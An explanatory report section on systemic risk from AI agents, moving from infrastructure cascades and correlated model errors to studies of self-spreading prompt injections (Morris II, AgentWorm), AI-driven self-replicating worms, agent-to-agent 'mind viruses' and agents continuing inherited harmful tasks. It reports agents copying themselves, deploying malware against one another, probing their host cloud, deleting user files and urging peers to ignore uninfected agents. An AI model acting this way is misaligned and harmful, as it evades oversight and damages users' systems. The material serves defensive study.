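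*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) poses a more serious challenge to the two-network model. The researchers coupled a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid to a simulated communications network, which a control centre used to detect overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before more lines failed. After 5 percent of the nodes failed at random, the grid met more of its customers' demand when the two networks were more closely coupled, even when local power cuts could disable communications nodes.

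Coupling did harm only in one version of the model, where generators and customers lost power as soon as their communications node failed. Korkali and colleagues consider that version unrealistic, because industry standards aim to prevent such failures and modern control systems usually have batteries. In their other versions, a substation can keep running after its computer loses contact. Under that rule, substation 2 in the six-district example would survive, and the cascade would end after the second round.

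Simple models may still show which kinds of network are fragile. Korkali and colleagues ranked five network structures by their resistance to random failure and got almost the same order from a topological model as from a power-flow model. Hines and colleagues also accept that topology gives some indication of general trends. This supports using simple models to compare designs, but it does not help an operator decide which substation to protect.

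Whether coupling helps a city therefore depends on what its equipment does when the controller stops sending instructions. A pump that holds its last setting can benefit from an AI controller and keep working without it, but one that shuts down without new instructions is closer to the extreme case. So is a driverless car that stops in traffic when it cannot continue.

### The dispute over Italy's 2003 blackout

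Buldyrev and colleagues presented the blackout that hit most of Italy on 28 September 2003 as a real-world example of their model. They wrote that power station shutdowns disabled parts of the communications network, and that the loss of communications shut down more power stations. Their only source for this was a 2008 modelling paper.

The official inquiry described a different sequence. According to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), written for UCTE, the association that coordinated continental Europe's grid operators, the blackout began at 3:01 a.m., when current jumped from a Swiss power line to a tree. Attempts to reconnect the line failed, and a second Swiss line took on much of its load. The second line could carry that load safely for only about 15 minutes, but the operators did not know this.

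Ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss coordination centre phoned Rome and asked Italy to import 300 megawatts less. The reduction took another ten minutes and was too small. At 3:25 the second line, probably sagging from the heat, also failed when current jumped to a tree. The remaining lines into Italy disconnected about 12 seconds later. Generators in Italy then shut down one after another, and the national grid collapsed after two and a half minutes. Berizzi (2004) adds in *The Italian 2003 blackout* that the automatic system for disconnecting customers could not reduce demand enough to match supply.

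UCTE's four main reasons were the failure to reconnect the first line, the operators' slow and inadequate response, electrical instability in Italy, and the maintenance of trees near power lines. UCTE did not list a breakdown of the communications network. The Swiss energy office, SFOE, had disputed the inquiry's interim findings on other grounds. It said the reasons given were the trigger rather than the cause, and it wanted binding rules for electricity trading across Europe.

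The blackout figure in the paper by Buldyrev and colleagues is also easy to misread, because it shows a simulation that uses real locations. The researchers assigned each server to the nearest power station and ran the model. Havlin and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original paper, call the figure a "cartoon" of a typical cascade, but *Multilayer Network Science* (2024), a review, presents it as the course of a real one. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) also accepts the two-network explanation, although its analysis found the Italian network robust to total failure, with some very vulnerable parts.

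Communications may well have failed in places after the power went out, but the inquiry's account explains the collapse without those failures. The collapse fits an overload cascade much better, because each lost line pushed more current onto the remaining lines. This doesn't affect the mathematics of the two-network model, but it does remove the model's best-known real example.

### Why a backup can fail with the original

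*Critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) distinguishes links that let units work together from dependency links, which tie the failure of one unit to the failure of others. A shared fault ties the failures of units together in the same way.

Shared faults undermine the usual case for backups. Suppose each copy of a dispatch system, main or backup, fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, any two copies will both fail on one day in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). But if a tenth of each copy's failures come from a flaw that all copies share, such as a bad update, that flaw alone will disable every copy on one day in 1,000.

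| Copies | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 100 |
| 2 | 1 day in 10,000 | About 1 day in 925 |
| 3 | 1 day in 1,000,000 | About 1 day in 1,000 |

Extra copies of a system protect only against faults that the copies do not share, so a third copy adds almost no protection when they share most of the remaining faults. The faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024 caused a shared failure.

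Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model. Suppose 20 city agencies each use an AI system that fails on one day in 100. If the systems fail independently, at least one agency has trouble on about 18 percent of days, but all 20 practically never fail together. If all 20 use one model and every failure is shared, all the agencies fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. The monoculture looks more reliable because it has trouble on fewer days, which may make it hard to argue against when the city buys its next system.

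Most theory of monoculture deals with hiring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) for the result that firms can end up worse off when they all hire with the same algorithm. One reason is that a second firm's ranking of applicants repeats the first firm's mistakes instead of correcting them. The paper also cites Bommasani and colleagues (2022) for the concern about systemic exclusion, in which every employer rejects the same person.

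Kim and colleagues tested this with real résumés and job descriptions, simulating 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random from a set of 20, about 20 percent got none. If every firm had used the same model for the same job, 75 percent would have gotten none.

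Peng and Garg argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get several offers have more choice and firms still hire about as many people. This is less reassuring for public services, because a resident whom several agencies wrongly flag for fraud doesn't benefit from other residents having more choice.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Buying from several AI companies does not fully solve the problem, because their models do not fail independently. Kim and colleagues found this when they compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choice. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

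Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. Different brand names also do not guarantee different models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

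Two studies from 2026 also found a large overlap in models' errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 70 percent of the time would reach about 95 percent by voting. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, so the models did differ, but voting did not reliably select the right answer.

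*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the models' errors are similar in size, averaging their three forecasts reduces the error variance by about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were independent. The comparison with people is rough because the human range comes from earlier research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, since every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

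None of these studies measured the failures that would worry a city most, such as several models following the same malicious instruction or going offline together. An agreement rate among wrong answers also doesn't show how often the models are wrong at the same time, which a city would need to know to judge how useful a backup would be.

Shared errors matter most directly when one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the same company. Using different models is still a reasonable defence, but a city would have to measure how often they make the same errors on its own tasks before treating one as an independent check on another.

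## Experiments with attacks that copy themselves

Since 2024, researchers have built malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent and tested them in closed environments. They have also built worms in which an AI model works out how to break into a computer and then installs a copy of the attacking software there. Unlike the instructions, which can spread only among agents that read one another's text, these worms can also reach servers, cameras and television boxes that have never run an agent.

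### The first demonstrations

The Morris II attack, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented in 2024, targeted AI email assistants. The assistants stored incoming emails and searched them for useful passages when drafting a reply. If an assistant retrieved an email containing the attacker's instruction, its language model could copy that instruction into the reply, along with private data from other emails. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply, and the cycle could start again. The researchers showed that this works on assistants they had built themselves, but not that any commercial product was vulnerable.

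In the same year, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari tested groups of agents that worked together on a task. In their attack, Prompt Infection, a malicious text spread from one agent to the others and could make them steal data or pass on false information. It spread even when the agents saw only part of one another's messages. Limiting what agents in different city departments share may therefore not be enough to prevent an outbreak.

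Agent Smith, by Xiangming Gu and colleagues (2024), was a much larger experiment, simulating up to a million agents that could read images. The agents all ran on the model LLaVA-1.5 and chatted in random pairs. One manipulated image in one agent's memory was enough to infect nearly all the others, and the number of infected agents grew exponentially. The design favoured the attack because random pairing mixed the agents evenly, as the simplest epidemic equations assume, and because the researchers had tailored the image to the one model that every agent used.

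The models in all three demonstrations are now several generations old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

### AgentWorm

In March 2026, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a worm on software that people were already using. In *ClawWorm*, they attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, which had more than 40,000 active instances. They later renamed the worm AgentWorm.

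An OpenClaw agent starts each session by reading a set of text files that describe its role and rules, and it can edit these files. If a malicious instruction gets into them, it survives a restart, and the model treats it as coming from the agent's owner. Morris II, by contrast, remained active only as long as an assistant kept retrieving the infected email.

The researchers ran several agents on one computer and let them communicate only through simulated chat channels. They infected the first agent by hand and left them all to act on their own, allowing up to three attempts to infect each target. The malicious instruction could arrive through a shared web page, an add-on package or a direct message. An attack counted as a success only if the new agent stored the instruction, carried out a harmful task after a restart and passed the instruction on during ordinary conversation.

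The first version of the paper reported a success rate of 64.5 percent over 1,800 trials with four language models. The current version adds a fifth model, Nemotron-3-Super, and reports 63 percent over 2,250 trials.

| Language model | Stored the instruction | Carried out the harmful task | Passed the instruction on | Did all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
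| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Kimi-K2.5 passed on the instruction more often than it carried out the harmful task. Some of its agents refused the task but still infected others, like people who carry a disease without symptoms. City-wide monitoring that looked only for harmful actions would miss these carriers.

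Repeating attacks raised their success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54 percent after one attempt to 78 percent after up to three. A security test that tries each attack only once could considerably understate the risk. Once an agent had stored the instruction, it did not remove it. In a separate test of 90 infections, the instruction was still there after five restarts in every case.

Attacks succeeded 82 percent of the time when they came in add-on packages, compared with 55 percent for direct messages and 51 percent for web pages. GLM-5 resisted most attacks by the other two routes but accepted 90 percent of those that came in a package. The supplier of an agent's add-ons could therefore be a source of contagion as well as of shared faults.

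Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five handoffs. The chains averaged 4.8 handoffs through packages, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 when each agent had to write out the instruction itself. In the last case, rewording gradually made the instruction vaguer and less authoritative, which weakened the infection. The limit of five probably cut many of the other chains short. But these tests used MiniMax-M2.5, the least resistant of the five models, so chains among other agents might be shorter.

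An adapted version of the attack succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a program developed separately from OpenClaw, so the attack does not depend on a flaw unique to OpenClaw. Hermes checks packages for suspicious commands and loads their full contents only when an agent needs them, which made infection harder but did not prevent it.

No infection lasted when the researchers turned on OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, which confines agents to an isolated workspace whose changes disappear at the end of the session. Blocking dangerous commands prevented the harmful task but only reduced spread from 76 to 70 percent. The researchers also examined 50 configuration files that users had published, including 14 from active deployments, and none had the sandbox switched on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the sample suggests that many operators leave the sandbox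 off, which is the default.

### A projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used these success rates to estimate how the worm might spread through all 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each agent contacts five others per cycle, a period of unspecified length, and that operators clean up 5 percent of infected agents per cycle. Cleaned agents can be infected again. With a success rate of 40 to 84 percent per contact, an infected agent would cause 2 to 4.2 new infections in the first cycle.

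The reproduction number, R0, is much higher because an infection lasts about 20 cycles on average. The researchers calculated it by dividing a continuous growth rate by a continuous recovery rate. If each infected agent infects two others in one cycle, the total triples, so the growth rate is ln 3, or about 1.10. Cleaning up 5 percent of infected agents per cycle gives a recovery rate of −ln 0.95, or about 0.051. R0 is therefore about 21. With 4.2 new infections per infected agent, it is about 32.

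| Language model | New infections per cycle | R0 with 5% cleaned up | Long-run share infected with 5% cleaned up | Long-run share infected with 50% cleaned up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.0 | 21 | 95% | 37% |
| Average of the five models | 3.2 | 28 | 96% | 51% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 4.2 | 32 | 97% | 58% |

The exact R0 depends on the method. Multiplying the new infections per cycle by 20 cycles would give 40 to 84 instead. Both ranges are far above the threshold of 1, so the conclusion that the worm would persist holds with either method.

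The projection depends much more on how many contacts each agent makes, which nobody measured. The researchers assumed five per cycle. A cycle also has no fixed length, so the projection cannot show whether an outbreak would take an hour or a month. In the researchers' own calculations, the worm dies out if each agent contacts only one other per cycle and operators clean up half the infected agents.

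The model also assumes that the agents are well mixed. An agent would have to keep meeting new ones to infect 21 others, so a city agent with five fixed partners could infect at most five.

The projection may overstate the spread because it treats every contact as a fresh chance of infection, while an agent that has rejected an instruction several times may go on rejecting it. But it also leaves out carriers that spread the instruction without carrying out the harmful task, because it uses only the share of attacks that succeeded at all three stages. Counting these carriers would raise the new infections per cycle with Kimi-K2.5 from 2 to about 2.75.

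Zhang and colleagues expect real outbreaks to spread more slowly than their test suggests, because other messages would distract the agents and people might notice suspicious requests. The projection shows what could happen if vulnerable agents mixed freely and operators rarely intervened, and is not a forecast for OpenClaw or a city.

### Worms driven by an AI model

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of methods for breaking into computers. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Such a worm can't infect computers that have the patch. An AI model could instead examine each computer and look for a method that works on it.

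Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai began by testing whether AI agents could copy themselves, which did not require breaking into another machine. In December 2024, they reported that an agent based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B started a separate working copy of itself in 50 percent of trials, and one based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B did so in 90 percent. In 2025, they found the same ability in 11 of 32 AI systems, including some whose models had only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), few enough to run on a personal computer.

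Palisade Research, a US group that studies AI risks, added that step in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). According to Euronews (2026), it tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba on computers where the researchers had planted security flaws. The models broke in, copied themselves and used the copies to attack more machines. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the results might look much less alarming in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

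Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), from the University of Toronto and its partners, reported the most complete experiment in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They released a prototype worm into an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. Each machine had common, known weaknesses. The worm used a freely available language model that runs on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing.

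When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed a copy of the language model there. Copies of the worm on smaller devices, which could not run the model, sent their queries to an infected machine that could. The worm did not need an AI company's service, so no company could stop it by closing an account.

The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human intervention. On average, the worm found 31.3 weaknesses, gained extensive control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

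Guan and colleagues report that the worm broke into 73.8 percent of the network. That figure matches 23.1 machines divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found. Divided by all 33 machines in the network, the share is 70 percent. The worm installed itself on 62 percent of the machines.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, estimates that a full attack succeeded about 37 percent of the time. But a worm that runs for a week can try again after a failure. If attempts were independent, three attempts would have about a 75 percent chance of producing at least one success. Attempts on the same machine are probably not independent, since an attack that fails because of a good defence is likely to fail again.

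The worm also read published security notices during the attack, which let it exploit three weaknesses that became public after its language model's training had ended. A city that takes weeks to install patches could therefore face attacks on weaknesses announced only days earlier, even from a worm with an older model.

The researchers had put a weakness on every machine, and nobody intervened for a week, so the experiment does not show how the worm would fare on a well-maintained network. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. In a real city, administrators might notice its traffic within hours, but a malicious developer could make it harder to detect.

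These worms need a person to release them, but an agent might create one without being told to. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite shared software to meet conflicting goals. They used self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. The researchers created the conflict on purpose, so the result does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but a city cannot assume that every worm comes from an outside attacker.

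### Anthropic's tests with television boxes

The Toronto worm needed at least some machines with GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic asked whether an AI worm could run on cheap household devices instead. They separately tested several abilities such a worm would need.

First, they connected 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a language model with 26 billion parameters across them. Each box held two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), so the boxes had to work together to produce any text. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. For illustration, an attack that required 50,000 tokens would take about a day and a half at that speed.

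Dividing a model this way also makes it fragile. If each box is online 99 percent of the time and the failures are independent, all 15 are online together only 86 percent of the time. A worm would need more devices to hold spare copies of each part of the model so that it could keep working when some boxes go offline.

Second, the researchers tested whether a model could set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. These ranged from small developer boards to data-centre chips, so most were not the household devices that worried the researchers.

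The third test measured spread across eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights are public, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had left the devices open, with no password, so breaking in was trivial. They describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success.

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, either. It was too large for the devices. The model has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server throughout, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. On each device, it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that could not have carried out the attack. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2.

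Another test suggests how small models might improve without new training. Copies of Qwen3.5-9B left notes for their successors about which methods had worked. The success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. In epidemic terms, the probability of transmission rose as the infection spread, whereas AgentWorm's instructions became less effective as they were reworded.

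### How near AI worms are

If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 on the test by the end of 2026. They think worms that carry their own model could become possible soon afterwards, with the number of infected devices doubling over a period of days. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further by suggesting that AI might be able to hijack the entire internet within a year.

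The projection extends a past trend. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have to break into devices with some protection, and do so at the speed that cheap hardware allows. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet seen a complete worm of this kind, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026).

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He did not think running a small model on cheap televisions amounted to a security crisis. Jessica Ji, a research analyst at Georgetown University, thought it reasonable to consider the scenario after the incidents with AI agents earlier in the year, but warned against treating it as a prediction. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible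 to shut down* (2026) reported her saying that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

Other specialists mostly accepted that such worms are possible but disagreed about their timing and novelty. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have expected serious concern to begin around the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms at Georgia Tech, also expects self-replicating models to appear. But he pointed out that older worms already infected many kinds of device, though people had to adapt the software for each new kind. He thought AI could take over that work, although Anthropic had not shown this convincingly.

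Martin's criticism applies well to the television boxes, but less well to AI worms in general. The Toronto prototype broke into machines, installed its own language model on some of them and used those copies to continue the attack. Its targets had planted weaknesses, but the whole cycle worked in one experiment. It is still unclear how well such a worm would cope with real defences on networks that contain GPUs. For networks of cheap devices, no published test covered here shows a small model completing the cycle.

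Vulnerable devices are common. Kimwolf, a conventional botnet (a network of devices hijacked by an attacker), infected more than two million devices at its peak. Most were off-brand Android television boxes, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). Two million boxes could form about 133,000 groups like Anthropic's. Their combined computing power would equal only about 40 specialised AI chips, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), so a worm of this size would run as many slow copies rather than one powerful system.

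But a botnet can cause disruption without much computing power. In 2016, attackers used Mirai, a botnet of cameras, routers and similar devices, to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic. Amazon, PayPal and many other services became unavailable to users in parts of the United States and Europe. A similar attack could start a cascade in a city whose agents depend on online services, even if the worm infected none of the agents.

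Anthropic argues that an AI worm would be hard to stop because it would have no central server to shut down. Experience with the Mirai malware suggests that such a worm might still be contained. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when an internet provider quarantined infected customers, 92 percent of the infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74 percent when customers received no notice.

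Removing 92 percent of infections in 14 days, at a constant rate, would be just enough to stop the growth of a worm that would otherwise double every 3.8 days. Anthropic's estimate of a doubling time of "days" is too imprecise to show whether an AI worm would spread faster than that. The calculation also assumes that providers everywhere would act at once and that an AI worm would be as easy to remove as Mirai. Many cheap devices never receive security updates, so they could be infected again after their owners clean them.

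## Experiments with goals and unsafe plans passed between agents

An agent can infect another without hacking it, either by persuading it to adopt a goal or by handing it an unsafe task that it then continues. Installing security patches on every computer in a city would not prevent this.

### A team of six coding agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion between AI agents. They use "mind virus" to mean an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on. Their first experiment put six agents on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. Five took tasks from a common queue, wrote files and sent one another messages. The sixth could only send messages, and its system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before anything else) gave it a belief and instructions to spread it.

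The researchers selected these prompts for their ability to spread. A language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote a pool of candidates, and the researchers tested each one on other agents. They used the prompts that spread best to produce the next generation, and usually ran this process for nine generations. The infection rates therefore show how well prompts can spread after this selection, not how often an ordinary message becomes contagious.

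Two of the beliefs, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly benign. The other two were about one country dominating the rest and AI dominating people.

The researchers used each agent's private memory file to decide whether it was infected. At the end of a run, they warned the agents that everything else would be wiped and gave them one last turn to write down what mattered. Another language model then scored each file from 0 to 3 for how clearly it advocated the belief, and only a 3 counted as an infection. An agent that had discussed whales at length but noted only its code would count as uninfected. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, never recorded the belief in AI welfare, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited ability.

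How far a belief spread depended on its content and on the model the agents ran on. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The benign beliefs spread much more widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents resisted the harmful beliefs but dropped their work to write whale-translation software. They also planned to contact whale researchers, although they had no email.

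The spread of infection also depended on the shape of the network. In one version, the infected agent could message all five other agents. In the other, it could message only one, which could reach the rest. Infection was much rarer in the second version because the message usually failed at the second handoff. The researchers had bred the prompts in the first version, where a prompt could do well without surviving a second handoff.

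Infected Gemini agents sometimes wrote programs to copy their manifesto into other files and changed settings so that it would reappear. In one of 20 trials, an agent probed the cloud service that hosted the experiment. Agents also often discussed converting or "purging" uninfected agents, and one told another to ignore or overwrite messages from an uninfected agent. If this happened among a city's agents, the uninfected ones would find it harder to correct the others.

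### Chains of agents that lose their memory

The coding agents could keep reminding one another of the belief, but agents that meet briefly on a large network cannot. The second experiment therefore tested whether a message could survive without reminders. Two agents talked for ten turns each, and the researchers then erased everything except the agents' files. If the second agent's files contained the message and instructions likely to make it spread the message, it went on to meet a new, clean agent. Some chains ran for ten handoffs.

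Each agent had a file called SOUL.md, whose contents went into its system prompt each time the agent started running. The file was modelled on the editable role files in OpenClaw, the software that AgentWorm attacked.

Most of the beliefs bred for the coding team did poorly in the chain. AI dominance and German dominance did not spread even to the first new agent, and concern for whales lasted only a few handoffs. The remaining three survived ten handoffs, but the agents carrying them showed little of the original belief when questioned. The researchers had to breed new versions for the chain.

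Even then, many messages changed as agents passed them on. One originally told agents that they depended on American technology and should promote it. Several handoffs later, agents were telling one another that they depended on their Linux operating system. In another chain, a stance on AI rights became a general promise to take other minds seriously. A message could lose its original content and still spread just as easily, whereas in AgentWorm, rewording weakened the infection. Such changes would complicate a clean-up, because a search for the original wording would miss the later versions.

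Most of the messages that kept their content included an instruction to copy the text word for word. Selection had favoured exact copying, which computer worms also rely on.

The researchers also bred messages that asked for an action instead of a belief. One got agents to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, another to secretly alter their programming tools, a third to delete a user's files and a fourth to run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They worked by making the action look useful. The deletion message, for example, described the files as rubbish left by a previous user of a shared machine. A message asking agents to leak secrets failed on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini.

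How well an infected agent spread these messages depended on where it had stored them.

| Where the sender kept the message | Share of later infections | Infected the next agent | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, placed there by the researchers (first agent) | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| SOUL.md, written by the agent itself | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
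| Other files only | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that had saved the message outside their standing instructions mostly either overlooked it when they resumed running or dismissed it, and they never mentioned it to the next agent. An operator could therefore prevent much of the spread by stopping agents from editing their own standing instructions, even if the agents remained just as easy to persuade.

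### How many contacts an outbreak needs

If an infected agent passes the message to a clean agent with probability p per encounter, the infection tends to grow when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. This cutoff is equivalent to the epidemic threshold, R0 = 1.

Weighting the last two rows of the table by their shares gives an average p of about 0.5, so each infected agent would have to meet more than two agents that are still clean for the message to keep spreading. If every agent kept the message only in other files, each infected agent would have to meet about six clean ones.

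The figure of two is probably low for a mixed population. It comes from the best of many messages the researchers bred. They ran most tests on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which they chose partly because they were relatively susceptible. They also arranged every meeting and gave most agents little else to do.

### What made agents resist

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages. Even the first agent, whose SOUL.md already contained the message, deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so when its SOUL.md was empty. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI dominance in the coding team, was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. A city therefore cannot assume that a more capable model is safer, or that a model that resists one kind of message will resist another.

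Infection also depended on an agent's setup and task. Agents with an empty SOUL.md caught the messages more easily. Infection fell when the researchers presented the conversation as contact through a social network, which led agents to treat the messages with more suspicion. Agents with coding tasks spread the messages less, mainly because infected agents focused on their project files and didn't pass the message on. A busy permit-processing agent might also spread fewer messages, but a city couldn't rely on this when the agent had little work, such as on a quiet night.

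The most effective protection was a short paragraph added to SOUL.md. It warned the agent that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on was one of them and should be refused. This completely stopped the four action messages from spreading. In many cases, the warned agent also "cured" its infected partner by persuading it to rewrite its SOUL.md.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to evolve messages that could get past the warning. They tested more than 150 over 15 generations on Claude Haiku 4.5. None spread beyond the first handoff, and the most successful made that handoff only about 5 percent of the time. They think the warning works because their messages die out unless they explicitly tell the agent to spread them, which is the kind of instruction the warning describes. A message that first persuaded the agent to ignore its system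 prompt might still get through.

Agents that take the warning literally could also block legitimate messages. An evacuation notice may tell each department to act and to forward the notice to its contractors, which is the pattern the warning tells agents to reject. A city would need to test warned agents on such notices before relying on the warning.

### Why the researchers call the risk limited

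Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses pose a real but currently limited risk. Developing one takes considerable work, and it may fail on another model or in another setting. Harmful ones must overcome the model's safety training, so improving that training also helps against them. An attacker often wouldn't need one. If several agents share a computer, the attacker can reach the machine by taking over just one agent, and on an open social network it is easier to post the same message thousands of times.

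The researchers also looked for mind viruses on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After removing a large spam campaign from 1.4 million posts, they searched the rest and found about 2,000 that seemed to be attempts to start one. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting in sync produced most of the traffic. A few other agents followed the request to repost, but there was no sign that their reposts led further agents to do the same, and activity faded when the seven accounts stopped. A quasi-religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, perhaps because people had taken an interest in it.

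An experiment on a local copy of such a network supported the same conclusion. Bred messages failed there because unrelated posts diluted them and the agents were more distrustful. The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only with a slight workaround, a message that asked agents to run an installation script that directly overwrote SOUL.md.

A mind virus may be better suited to a city's internal network than to an open one. The agent that can issue payments or close a road may be reachable only through several others, so an attacker who controls the public complaints agent would need a message that survives each handoff. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect this kind of network to become more common in companies. They also point out that once many agents are infected, operators would have to reset most of them at the same time, because any still infected could reinfect the others.

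Monitoring for suspicious vocabulary would be an unreliable defence. The bred messages were full of words like resonance, nodes and consciousness, as are some AI personas that spread through human users. The language model used this style nearly as much before any selection, so it came mainly from the model. Removing the style usually weakened a message, especially a harmful one, but some messages spread well without it.

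### Unfinished harmful tasks

An agent may continue a harmful task without being persuaded to. Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20 to test what an agent does when it inherits such a task halfway through. Its 20 scenarios include customer refunds, medical records, responses to security incidents and cloud recovery. In each one, the agent has four tools: two for inspecting the case, one that does the harm and one that completes the job safely.

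The researchers ran every scenario under three conditions. In the normal condition, the agent received a legitimate task. In the second, it received a direct request to do the harm. In the third, it received a history followed by a single new instruction, "Continue". In that history, an earlier agent had accepted the harmful request, inspected the case and issued the harmful command, but the command had not yet run. A version of Qwen with weakened safety behaviour wrote all the histories. A log that the agent could not alter recorded whether the agent then carried out the harmful action itself.

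| Language model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after an unsafe history | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

GLM-5.3-Flash refused or failed to carry out nine in ten direct requests, but it caused the harm in four in ten of the same scenarios when it inherited them through a history. A safety test that uses only direct requests would miss this. The Qwen row is less informative because the same model wrote the histories and obeyed nearly every direct request.

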